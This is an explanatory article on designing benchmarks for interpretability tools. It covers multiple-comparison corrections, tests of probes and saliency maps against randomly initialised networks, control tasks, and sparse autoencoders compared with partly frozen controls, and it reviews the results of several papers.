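# Designing benchmarks for interpretability tools: negative controls, held-out corpora and confidence intervals over seeds

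## What a benchmark of an interpretability tool measures, and how it goes wrong

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Training, rather than a designer, determines what these numbers represent. An interpretability tool takes a trained network and returns a claim about what it represents or how it computes. A benchmark uses a set of test cases and a scoring rule to estimate how often the tool's claims are right. The mistake that causes the most trouble is a false positive, where the tool reports a property or mechanism that is absent.

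The tools are quite different from one another. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether the word "runs" is a noun or a verb. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. One feature might be active only on text about tax law. An automated explanation is a description of a feature, such as "mentions of tax law", that a language model writes after reading passages where the feature is active. Its autointerpretability score measures how well the description lets another model predict when the feature is active.

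A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that the tool identifies as carrying out a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a small example. A network given "A B C A B" should predict C. One component copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also carries a trace of the B before it. When the network reaches the second B, another component finds that trace at the position of C and raises the probability of C in the output. These two components make up the circuit.

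### Marking without an answer key

People can check a classifier that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs by labeling the photographs and counting the errors, but they have no such labels for a claim about the inside of a network. Suppose a probe reads part of speech from a network's sixth layer with 90% accuracy on new sentences. That figure measures how well the probe predicts parts of speech. People usually cite it as evidence that the network works out grammar by its sixth layer, but they have no reference answer to check that claim against.

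*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of evaluation to this missing ground truth. It constructs artificial cases in which the right explanation is known, and nine widely used methods showed significant limitations on them. *Pando* (2026) similarly uses a known decision tree as the true answer. Without a known answer, evaluation tends to rely on plausibility. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often present selected examples, leave out failures and skip comparisons with random activations, and that they more readily show how understandable an explanation is than whether it matches the mechanism. Such evaluations could accept a well-worded explanation of a mechanism that does not exist.

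It is hard to be certain how a trained language model keeps track of the subject of a sentence, but if we replace the model's weights with random numbers, we can be confident that no learned mechanism for doing so remains. A benchmark can therefore count a tool's false positives on the randomized model, even when it cannot fully check a true finding.

### The dead salmon

A similar episode occurred in brain imaging. Functional MRI divides the brain into small volumes called voxels and records a signal from each that depends on blood oxygen. Analysts then test whether the signal in each voxel changes during a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

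The analysis compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. A voxel counted as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a thousand tests (p < 0.001) and if it belonged to a group of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 counted as active, and several of these formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, 8,064 tests should yield about eight false positives. Finding sixteen isn't very surprising, because neighbouring voxels are not independent. The standard preparation of the images smooths them, so noise that raises the signal in one voxel also raises it in those around it, and false positives tend to cluster. This is also why a minimum cluster size protects less than one might hope. When Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with corrections for the number of tests, no active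 voxels remained, even at a very lenient threshold of 25%.

The omission mocked in the salmon study was common. In the full article, published in 2010 under the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging papers from 2008 had made such a correction: 193 of 260 in *NeuroImage*, 42 of 68 in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, and 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. The study later won an Ig Nobel prize, and a Scientific American blog post at the time, *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, credited it with changing how people in the field think about correction.

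### Multiple comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of the cases where there is nothing to find. In 100 independent tests on pure noise, about five will come out positive, and the chance of at least one positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated overall error rate, α, by the number of tests, *m*, and a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most α/*m*. With α at 5%, the threshold is 0.0005 for 100 tests and about 0.000006 for the salmon's 8,064 voxels. This keeps the probability of any false positive across all the tests to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

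The Bonferroni correction makes it easier to miss real effects. When tests overlap heavily, as those on neighbouring voxels do, the threshold is stricter than necessary, and Bennett and colleagues themselves considered Bonferroni too conservative for most brain-imaging data. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Go Figure* that strict thresholds show only a small part of the results, so two studies of the same effect can look contradictory. A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings, instead of the chance of getting any false positives.

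This problem arises quickly in interpretability work because *m*, the number of tests, is large and easy to undercount. Suppose a researcher tests each of 16,000 SAE features for a correlation with sentiment at the 5% level. About 800 will pass by chance even if none is related to sentiment. Tests on layers and settings that the researcher tried and dropped also count toward *m*.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) re-enacts the dead salmon study with BERT, a language model. It gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and tested whether the main axes of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some did at the 5% level without correction for multiple tests, though the correlations were weak and would probably not survive a correction. A probe trained on the same random activations also predicted sentiment with non-trivial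 accuracy. This is a different problem, because it can persist even after correcting for the number of tests.

### Controls, held-out text and repeated runs

Three kinds of safeguard go beyond correcting a threshold, and they come with some vocabulary.

A negative control, such as the salmon, is a test case that is certain to lack the property being sought, so any finding is an error. A null model is a network or tool with the same architecture as the real one but with its relevant structure randomised, such as the BERT with random weights. A hard negative is a negative control that shares surface features with the positive cases, such as their words, topic or format. For a probe meant to detect false statements about cities, a cake recipe is an easy negative, while a true statement about a city in almost the same words as a false one is a hard negative. A probe that has only learned to recognise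 cities will wrongly flag the true statement. A benchmark also needs positive cases, because otherwise a tool that never reports anything would get a perfect score.

A held-out corpus is a whole text source, such as a collection of court rulings, that nobody used to fit, select or tune the tool. It is a stricter test than the usual random tenth of the data. If a feature responds to one website's formatting, the random tenth will contain the same formatting, and the explanation "legal language" may seem correct until someone tests it on rulings from another source.

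A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of one run, such as a network's initial weights or the order in which it sees its training data. The word also means one independent run of training or of the tool. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. A common method is the bootstrap. With scores from ten seeds, the analyst draws ten scores at random, putting each back before drawing the next, averages them, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages.

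Running a thousand prompts through a single network shows how the result varies from prompt to prompt, but gives almost no information about what another training run would have produced. A seed-level confidence interval is therefore computed from a sample of whole training runs.

### Four kinds of error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an interpretability finding can go wrong, and the safeguards work better against some than others.

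The familiar problem is estimation error, which occurs when the result depends on the particular sample, seed or setting, or when the analyst has not corrected for the number of tests. For example, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds can learn partly different features. Confidence intervals over seeds are designed to show this variation, and Barez and colleagues recommend running a tool under several seeds and measuring how far the findings agree. Negative controls also help by showing how often the whole procedure reports a finding when there is only noise. Testing on a held-out corpus captures the variation between text sources.

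Under misspecification, even the best explanation the tool can give fits badly. Suppose a network marks a property by activating exactly one of two neurons. A linear probe draws a single straight boundary, and no straight boundary gets more than three of the four combinations right. Repeating the run with different seeds will not reveal the problem, because every seed may miss by about the same margin, which makes the confidence interval narrow. A negative control will not reveal it either, because it contains nothing for the tool to describe badly. The problem shows in the error that remains after the best possible fit. A held-out corpus gives a more reliable estimate of that error, but the benchmark still has to report it.

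A measurement and a claim are mismatched when the number is correct but doesn't support the claim. The probe on the random BERT is an example. It could read sentiment from the activations to some degree, but a network with random weights has not learned to compute sentiment. Presumably enough of the original wording survived the random layers for the probe to compute sentiment itself. Null models catch much of this, and comparison with randomised networks has become a formal test for probes. Held-out corpora catch a related error, in which someone measures a feature on one collection of text and then describes its behaviour on text in general. But none of the three safeguards can establish that a network *uses* what a probe can read. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftover information that no later layer uses. Testing for use requires removing or swapping the information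 and observing how the output changes.

The remaining problem is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives a 0 or a 1 and copies it to two internal nodes, A and B. The output is 1 if either node is 1. With only one of the nodes, the network still gives the right output for every input. So "the circuit is A" and "the circuit is B" are both faithful to the behaviour, and we can't choose between them by preferring the smaller circuit, because they are the same size and play symmetrical roles.

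The number of explanations that fit one behaviour can be very large. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). They enumerated every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each of these allowed, on average, about 536 consistent readings of what its neurons compute. When they repeated this on many small networks, none had a unique circuit interpretation. These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same enumeration on a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might fade at scale, but say this would need to be shown.

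None of the three safeguards solves this problem. In the two-node network, circuit A is not an artefact of noise, so it would pass a comparison with a null model. New text may rule out some candidates in a larger network, but it can't distinguish A from B here because they agree on every possible input. Repeated runs can even mislead, since a search procedure that always examines A first will return A under every seed, producing a tight confidence interval even though the choice of A over B was arbitrary.

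Richer interventions help distinguish the candidates. If A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but "the circuit is B" predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the other candidate in the same way, leaving only the circuit that contains both nodes. In a large network, however, it is often unclear which interventions would separate the candidates. Another option is the pragmatic view, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation need not be unique so long as it predicts and controls behaviour. A benchmark's designer has to take a position on uniqueness, because a benchmark that accepts only one circuit will count some faithful explanations as false positives.

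## Probes compared with randomly initialised copies of the model

A probe can read sentiment even from a BERT with random weights, so its accuracy on a trained network means little without the same probe's accuracy on an untrained one for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test and applies it to three familiar probing tasks.

### The randomisation test

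Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training has made part of speech easier to read from a network's sixth layer. The test goes as follows:

1. Fit the probe on the trained network's activations and record its score on sentences held back from the fitting.
2. Give a copy of the network new random weights, run the same sentences through it, fit a new probe in the same way and record its score.
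3. Repeat step 2 until there are *B* copies, and so *B* null scores.
4. Count the null scores that are at least as high as the trained network's score. Call this number *k* and compute p = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If three of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the *B* + 1 networks in the comparison. If training made no difference to what the probe can read, the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the others, so, leaving ties aside, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It ranks *k*th or better with probability *k*/(*B* + 1), which is the p-value that the formula gives to *k*th place. At the 5% level, the test therefore gives a false positive at most 5% of the time, whatever *B* is.

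Dividing *k* by *B* instead would break this guarantee. With 20 copies, *k*/*B* is at most 0.05 whenever the trained network ranks first or second, which happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%. With the added 1, the p-value is at most 0.05 only when the trained network ranks first, which has a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. Dividing by *B* can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of copies could justify.

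### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

All three experiments use 100 random copies and ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts, fits the probe on nine, scores it on the remaining one, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once.

For sentiment, the experiment averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and fitted a linear probe at each layer. On the trained network, the probe beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. However, no layer was distinguishable from the random copies at the 5% level, meaning that at each layer at least five of the 100 copies did as well as the trained BERT or better. The random layers probably preserve enough of the wording for a probe to detect sentiment, since words like "awful" and "wonderful" are strong clues in a film review.

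BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the copies grew toward the later layers, and more sentences, or a better summary than a plain average, might well show a reliable difference there. But a comparison with random guessing would have made every layer look like a clear success.

The part-of-speech experiment used single words from 500 sentences in CoNLL-2003, a collection of tagged news text. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. The effects were much smaller against the random copies than against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag, and only the middle layers scored significantly higher than the copies.

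The experiment on places uses Pythia-160M, a small language model. The probe is a linear regression that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations on its name. The copies keep the trained embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up for each token before any other processing, and have random weights only in the blocks, the layers stacked on top of the embeddings. The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts.

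The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the null scores. A slight gap can span that many standard deviations if the random copies all score nearly the same, so the plain difference in R² is worth reporting as well.

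*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the model eventually learns to encode space beyond the geometry of its embeddings. The comparison with random blocks isn't enough to support this conclusion, because random blocks lose information. If the trained blocks passed the embeddings along unchanged, the last layer would still score 0.45 and beat the copies' 0.38, even though the blocks had computed nothing about places. The conclusion also requires the last layer to score above 0.45.

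### How many copies the test needs

With *B* randomly initialised copies, the smallest p-value the test can return is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100. Both are low enough for testing a single layer at the 0.05 level. But the BERT in these experiments and Pythia-160M have 12 layers each, and testing all of them requires a correction for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which no layer can reach with 100 copies, however far its score is above the null. The part-of-speech result therefore holds only when each middle layer is considered separately.

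To reach the threshold, *B* + 1 must be at least 240, so the test needs at least 239 copies. With 239 copies, a layer passes only if it scores higher than all of them, because a single copy that matches it raises p to 2/240, or 0.0083. The test needs at least 479 copies for a layer to pass when one copy matches it.

Two alternatives need fewer copies. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual way to control the false discovery rate, ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with twice that, and so on. The third smallest has to be at most 0.0125, so three layers that each beat all 100 copies would pass together, but two alone would not. The other alternative is to reduce each network to one number, such as its best layer's score after putting all layers on a common scale across the 101 networks. This requires only one test, so 100 copies are enough, but it shows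 only that some layer stands out.

Testing probes on more randomly initialised copies takes little compute. The copies need no training, and 239 of them, with 12 layers each and ten folds per layer, require 28,680 small regressions. SAEs also find plausible features in random networks, but the same test takes much more compute for them because each copy needs its own SAE.

The 100 null scores measure only how much randomly initialised networks differ from one another, so a significant result supports a claim about this particular BERT. A claim about BERTs in general would need several BERTs trained from different seeds, however many random copies were used.

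### Choosing what to randomise

Randomising the whole network, including the embeddings, tests whether training made the property easier to read, but not where in the network the change occurred. Randomising only the blocks tests whether the trained blocks add anything to the embeddings. The choice changes how to interpret Pythia's R² of 0.45. Training produced the embeddings too, so that score could count as something the model learned if the copies have random embeddings, but it is part of the baseline if they keep the trained ones.

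Shuffling the labels leaves the trained network unchanged. The researcher reassigns the "positive" and "negative" labels at random among the reviews, refits the probe, and repeats this *B* times. This tests only whether the activations have any relation to sentiment at all, and a randomly initialised BERT could pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests random rotations of the activations as a null. These are useless for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same score. They make more sense for a claim about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes the neurons' activations.

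The main objection to this comparison is that random networks preserve much of the information in their input, so a probe that scores highly on a random copy may be detecting real information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that the early layers in the part-of-speech experiment do carry information about parts of speech. Much of it is already linearly available in the token embeddings and survives the random layers, so a layer that fails the test doesn't necessarily lack it. The reply is that the test should measure the trained network's improvement over the null, because a comparison with guessing doesn't separate what the network computed from what was already in its input.

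This seems right when the claim is about what a network has learned or computes. It matters less to someone who wants a working detector and cares about the accuracy itself. The increment is also hard to see when the random copies already score close to 100%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore suggests adding a task whose answer no linear probe can read from the tokens alone.

### The older test for saliency maps

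Rerunning a tool on a randomised network became well known through work on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered to an image classifier's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backprop modifies the gradient by dropping negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer.

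In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network. They took Inception v3, a trained image classifier, and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 stages, working back from the output. After each stage they compared the new map with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact.

A separate test uses networks trained on shuffled labels until they classify over 95% of the training images correctly. Such a network can only have memorised the labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. A map that explains how a classifier connects images to labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

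Gradient maps and GradCAM passed these tests. Guided Backprop and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed however much of the network was random. In one example, Guided Backprop gave virtually the same map for a network trained to estimate a patient's age from a bone X-ray and for one with entirely random weights. The failing methods' maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that doesn't use a network.

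Adebayo and colleagues identified one source of this resemblance in a network with a single convolutional layer. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform patch of the image and changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces a map that highlights edges.

A method's result can depend on how one compares the maps. Integrated Gradients combines the gradient with the input image, and its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation. The correlation between the maps stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

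Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could explain the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to the digit simply because it is there. The correct map for a trained network also highlights the digit, so the two maps can match even if the method is sound.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct saliency map should differ between trained and untrained networks. In one, they put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a certain group of classes. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one. It passed the check on these tasks, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful method must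 depend on the network, but they worry that a carefully designed version of the check may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems. First, the check rewards noise. A map of random dots bears no relation to any other map, so it gets a nearly perfect score for changing when the network changes. Second, randomising from the top leaves the lower layers as they were. If those layers ignore a stretch of grass, the output can't depend on the grass before or after the randomisation, so a faithful map should leave it blank both times, and the two maps should be somewhat similar.

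Binder and colleagues also tested whether blurring the parts of an image that the maps highlighted changed the output. Guided Backprop did substantially better on this test than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, though it had done worse than both in the randomisation check. They concluded that nobody should rank methods by the randomisation check alone. Yona and Greenfeld's point might account for the X-ray example, since the picture contains little besides bones. Binder and colleagues' point about intact lower layers doesn't, because every layer was random.

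Researchers still use this check, and still read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed a lot when the network's weights were random, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, although a map of random dots would also have passed the check.

Probes avoid the problem with noise because noisy activations lower a probe's score. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies, however. An untrained network can give nearly the right answer when a probe is tested on parts of speech, just as it can when a saliency map is tested on an image of a lone digit, so comparing it with the trained network reveals little about what training added.

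### Control tasks

In this comparison, a probe is trained for the same task on a randomly initialised copy of the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead kept the network and replaced the task with a meaningless one, to see how much a probe can learn by itself.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, choosing tags that are common in real text more often. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "run" might always be an adjective. No network could have learned these tags from language, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words missing from its training data.

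Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They measured it on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using linear probes and probes with one hidden layer. They also included an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, which amounts to randomising the blocks and keeping the embeddings.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
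|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. But the larger probe also learned 92.8% of the random tags, so its 97.3% on the real ones is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and units during training, didn't reliably help.

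Selectivity and the comparison with an untrained network can support different conclusions. ELMo's second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points on the real tags, which suggests that training added almost nothing, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the probe on the untrained network relies on recognising words. Words are harder to recognise in ELMo's second layer, so a probe that still gets 96.6% there must be using something else. This inference is reasonable, but selectivity rises whenever a layer makes words harder to recognise, so it doesn't by itself measure how much grammar the layer contains.

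The control task has been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the task is fairly trivial and the best model for it purely memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether all the accuracy on random tags comes from the probe. Its method prompts the language model, with no separate classifier, and still got 74.48% of the random tags right. Judged by selectivity, this would be the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

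*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising thousands of arbitrary tags takes many bits, so a probe that does this scores poorly even if its final accuracy is high. Researchers therefore don't need to tune the probe's size to make it selective.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the labels to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning. The probes predict whether patching an activation into the model, in place of the one it would have computed, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting an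 activation's position.

One control gives every activation at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the labels no longer match individual activations. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

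## Sparse autoencoders compared with partly random ones

The probing experiments randomised the network but not the tool. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can also randomise the tool, because an SAE is itself a trained network. Its training is supposed to find the features. If an SAE with random parts scores as well as a fully trained one, the score is poor evidence that training found anything.

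### How an SAE works

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents many more features than its activations have dimensions. A layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, produces a vector of 2,304 numbers for each token. Under this hypothesis, that vector is a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger set.

An SAE tries to recover that sum in two steps. The encoder takes an activation **x** and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

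**z** = *f*(W_enc **x** + b_enc)

The function *f* sets most of the strengths to zero, so **z** is called a sparse code. The decoder stores one direction per feature, as the columns of W_dec. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + b_dec

Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths, which discourages the SAE from using many features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

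Newer designs mostly control the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch, so some activations get more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The average number of active features is called L0.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. It doesn't measure what the features mean or whether the network uses them, so researchers use other scores to judge both.

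### The four usual scores

Explained variance measures how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the activations' average squared distance from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) scored autointerpretability by having GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and describe what they share. A second copy of the model then used the description to judge which of 100 new passages activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of these judgments. Half of the new passages activate the feature, so guessing gives 0.5. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) object that this kind of score makes it hard to separate the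 quality of the description from the interpretability of the feature.

Sparse probing tests whether single features match known concepts, such as positive sentiment or a programming language. The analyst picks the feature whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a linear probe on that feature alone. The score is the probe's accuracy, and random guessing would score 0.5.

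Causal editing tests whether changing features changes the model's output in the intended way. The benchmark RAVEL starts from a fact such as "Paris is in France". It trains a mask that selects which features to copy from "Tokyo" into "Paris", decodes the result and puts it back into the model. A good edit changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving other attributes unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5.

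Autointerpretability and sparse probing use only the sparse code, so they depend on the encoder. Explained variance and causal editing also depend on the decoder's directions.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as these features and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. Each SAE had a dictionary of 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, to match the data. To measure recovery, they took each true feature's cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

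When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which uses a hierarchical dictionary) SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match above 0.8.

In the other setting, some features were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models. The most common appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. Explained variance was 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

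An SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering the true features poorly. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning the rest. Directions that don't match true features also help reconstruction, since any 20 directions fixed in advance capture about a fifth of a random vector's squared length in 100 dimensions. Choosing the 20 from 3,200 to suit each vector captures much more.

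TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equal-frequency task was solvable, so the other designs didn't fail because the task was impossible. It also shows that small design differences can matter a lot, since TopK and BatchTopK differ mainly in whether the limit on active features applies to each activation or across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit. The advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where partly random TopK SAEs again came close to the trained one.

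The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. A TopK SAE with 20 active features and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 explained almost the same fraction of the variance, 0.897 and 0.891. But the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.644 for the TopK SAE and 0.489 for the BatchTopK SAE.

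Reconstruction can also improve on a real model while the features become less useful. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that is active on a sentence stays active on a paraphrase. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowered this rate for rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, averaged over three dictionary sizes. The same change lowered the reconstruction error in the largest dictionary from 1.35 to 0.89.

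### Freezing parts of the SAE

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three controls:

- In the **frozen decoder**, every feature's direction is random and stays fixed. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, directions start out random and can move. If a direction's cosine similarity with its starting point falls below 0.8, training pulls it back to that limit.
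- In the **frozen encoder**, the pattern each feature responds to is random and fixed. Training adjusts only the threshold for activation and the decoder.

They trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 features for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

In their summary, they report that the controls match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The three control scores come from two different controls. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 in interpretability (0.88 in the main text) and 0.73 in causal editing, while the fully frozen decoder scored 0.69 in sparse probing. The full scores for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active features and averaged over three seeds, show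 how the controls differ.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No control matches the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder equals it in causal editing but scores six points lower in probing with one feature and almost thirteen points lower with five. The frozen decoder does better than the soft-frozen one in probing but much worse in editing.

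The significance tests show a similar split. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the trained SAE scored higher than each control, across both models, two SAE designs and different ways of drawing the random values. In one-feature probing and causal editing, the trained SAE scored significantly higher than the fully frozen controls in 39 of 48 comparisons, but significantly higher than the soft-frozen decoder in only 2 of 12. The evidence for the claim that the controls match trained SAEs therefore comes mainly from the soft-frozen decoder.

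### How random the controls are

A soft-frozen direction that has moved as far as allowed from its random start **r** can be written as 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**, where **u** is a learned unit vector perpendicular to **r**. Up to 36% of the direction's squared length can therefore be learned, since 0.6² = 0.36.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given true feature lying within reach of one of the 73,728 random starts is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so the control almost certainly can't reproduce the feature's exact direction. But each of the control's directions can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The similarity can be higher when several of the control's directions combine. If four are equally active and share the same learned part, their random parts mostly cancel, and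 their sum has a similarity of about 0.83 with the learned direction.

The table also includes results under stricter limits, which appear between those for the fully trained SAE and those for a decoder frozen at directions drawn uniformly at random.

| Minimum cosine with random start | Squared length that can be learned | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
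| No limit | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Completely frozen | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues take the small changes in probing and editing between 0.80 and 0.95 as a sign that these scores depend little on what the decoder has learned. For causal editing, the last row suggests instead that a small learned part of the decoder may account for most of the improvement from training. Letting training choose just 10% of the squared length closes three quarters of the gap between the completely frozen decoder and the trained one.

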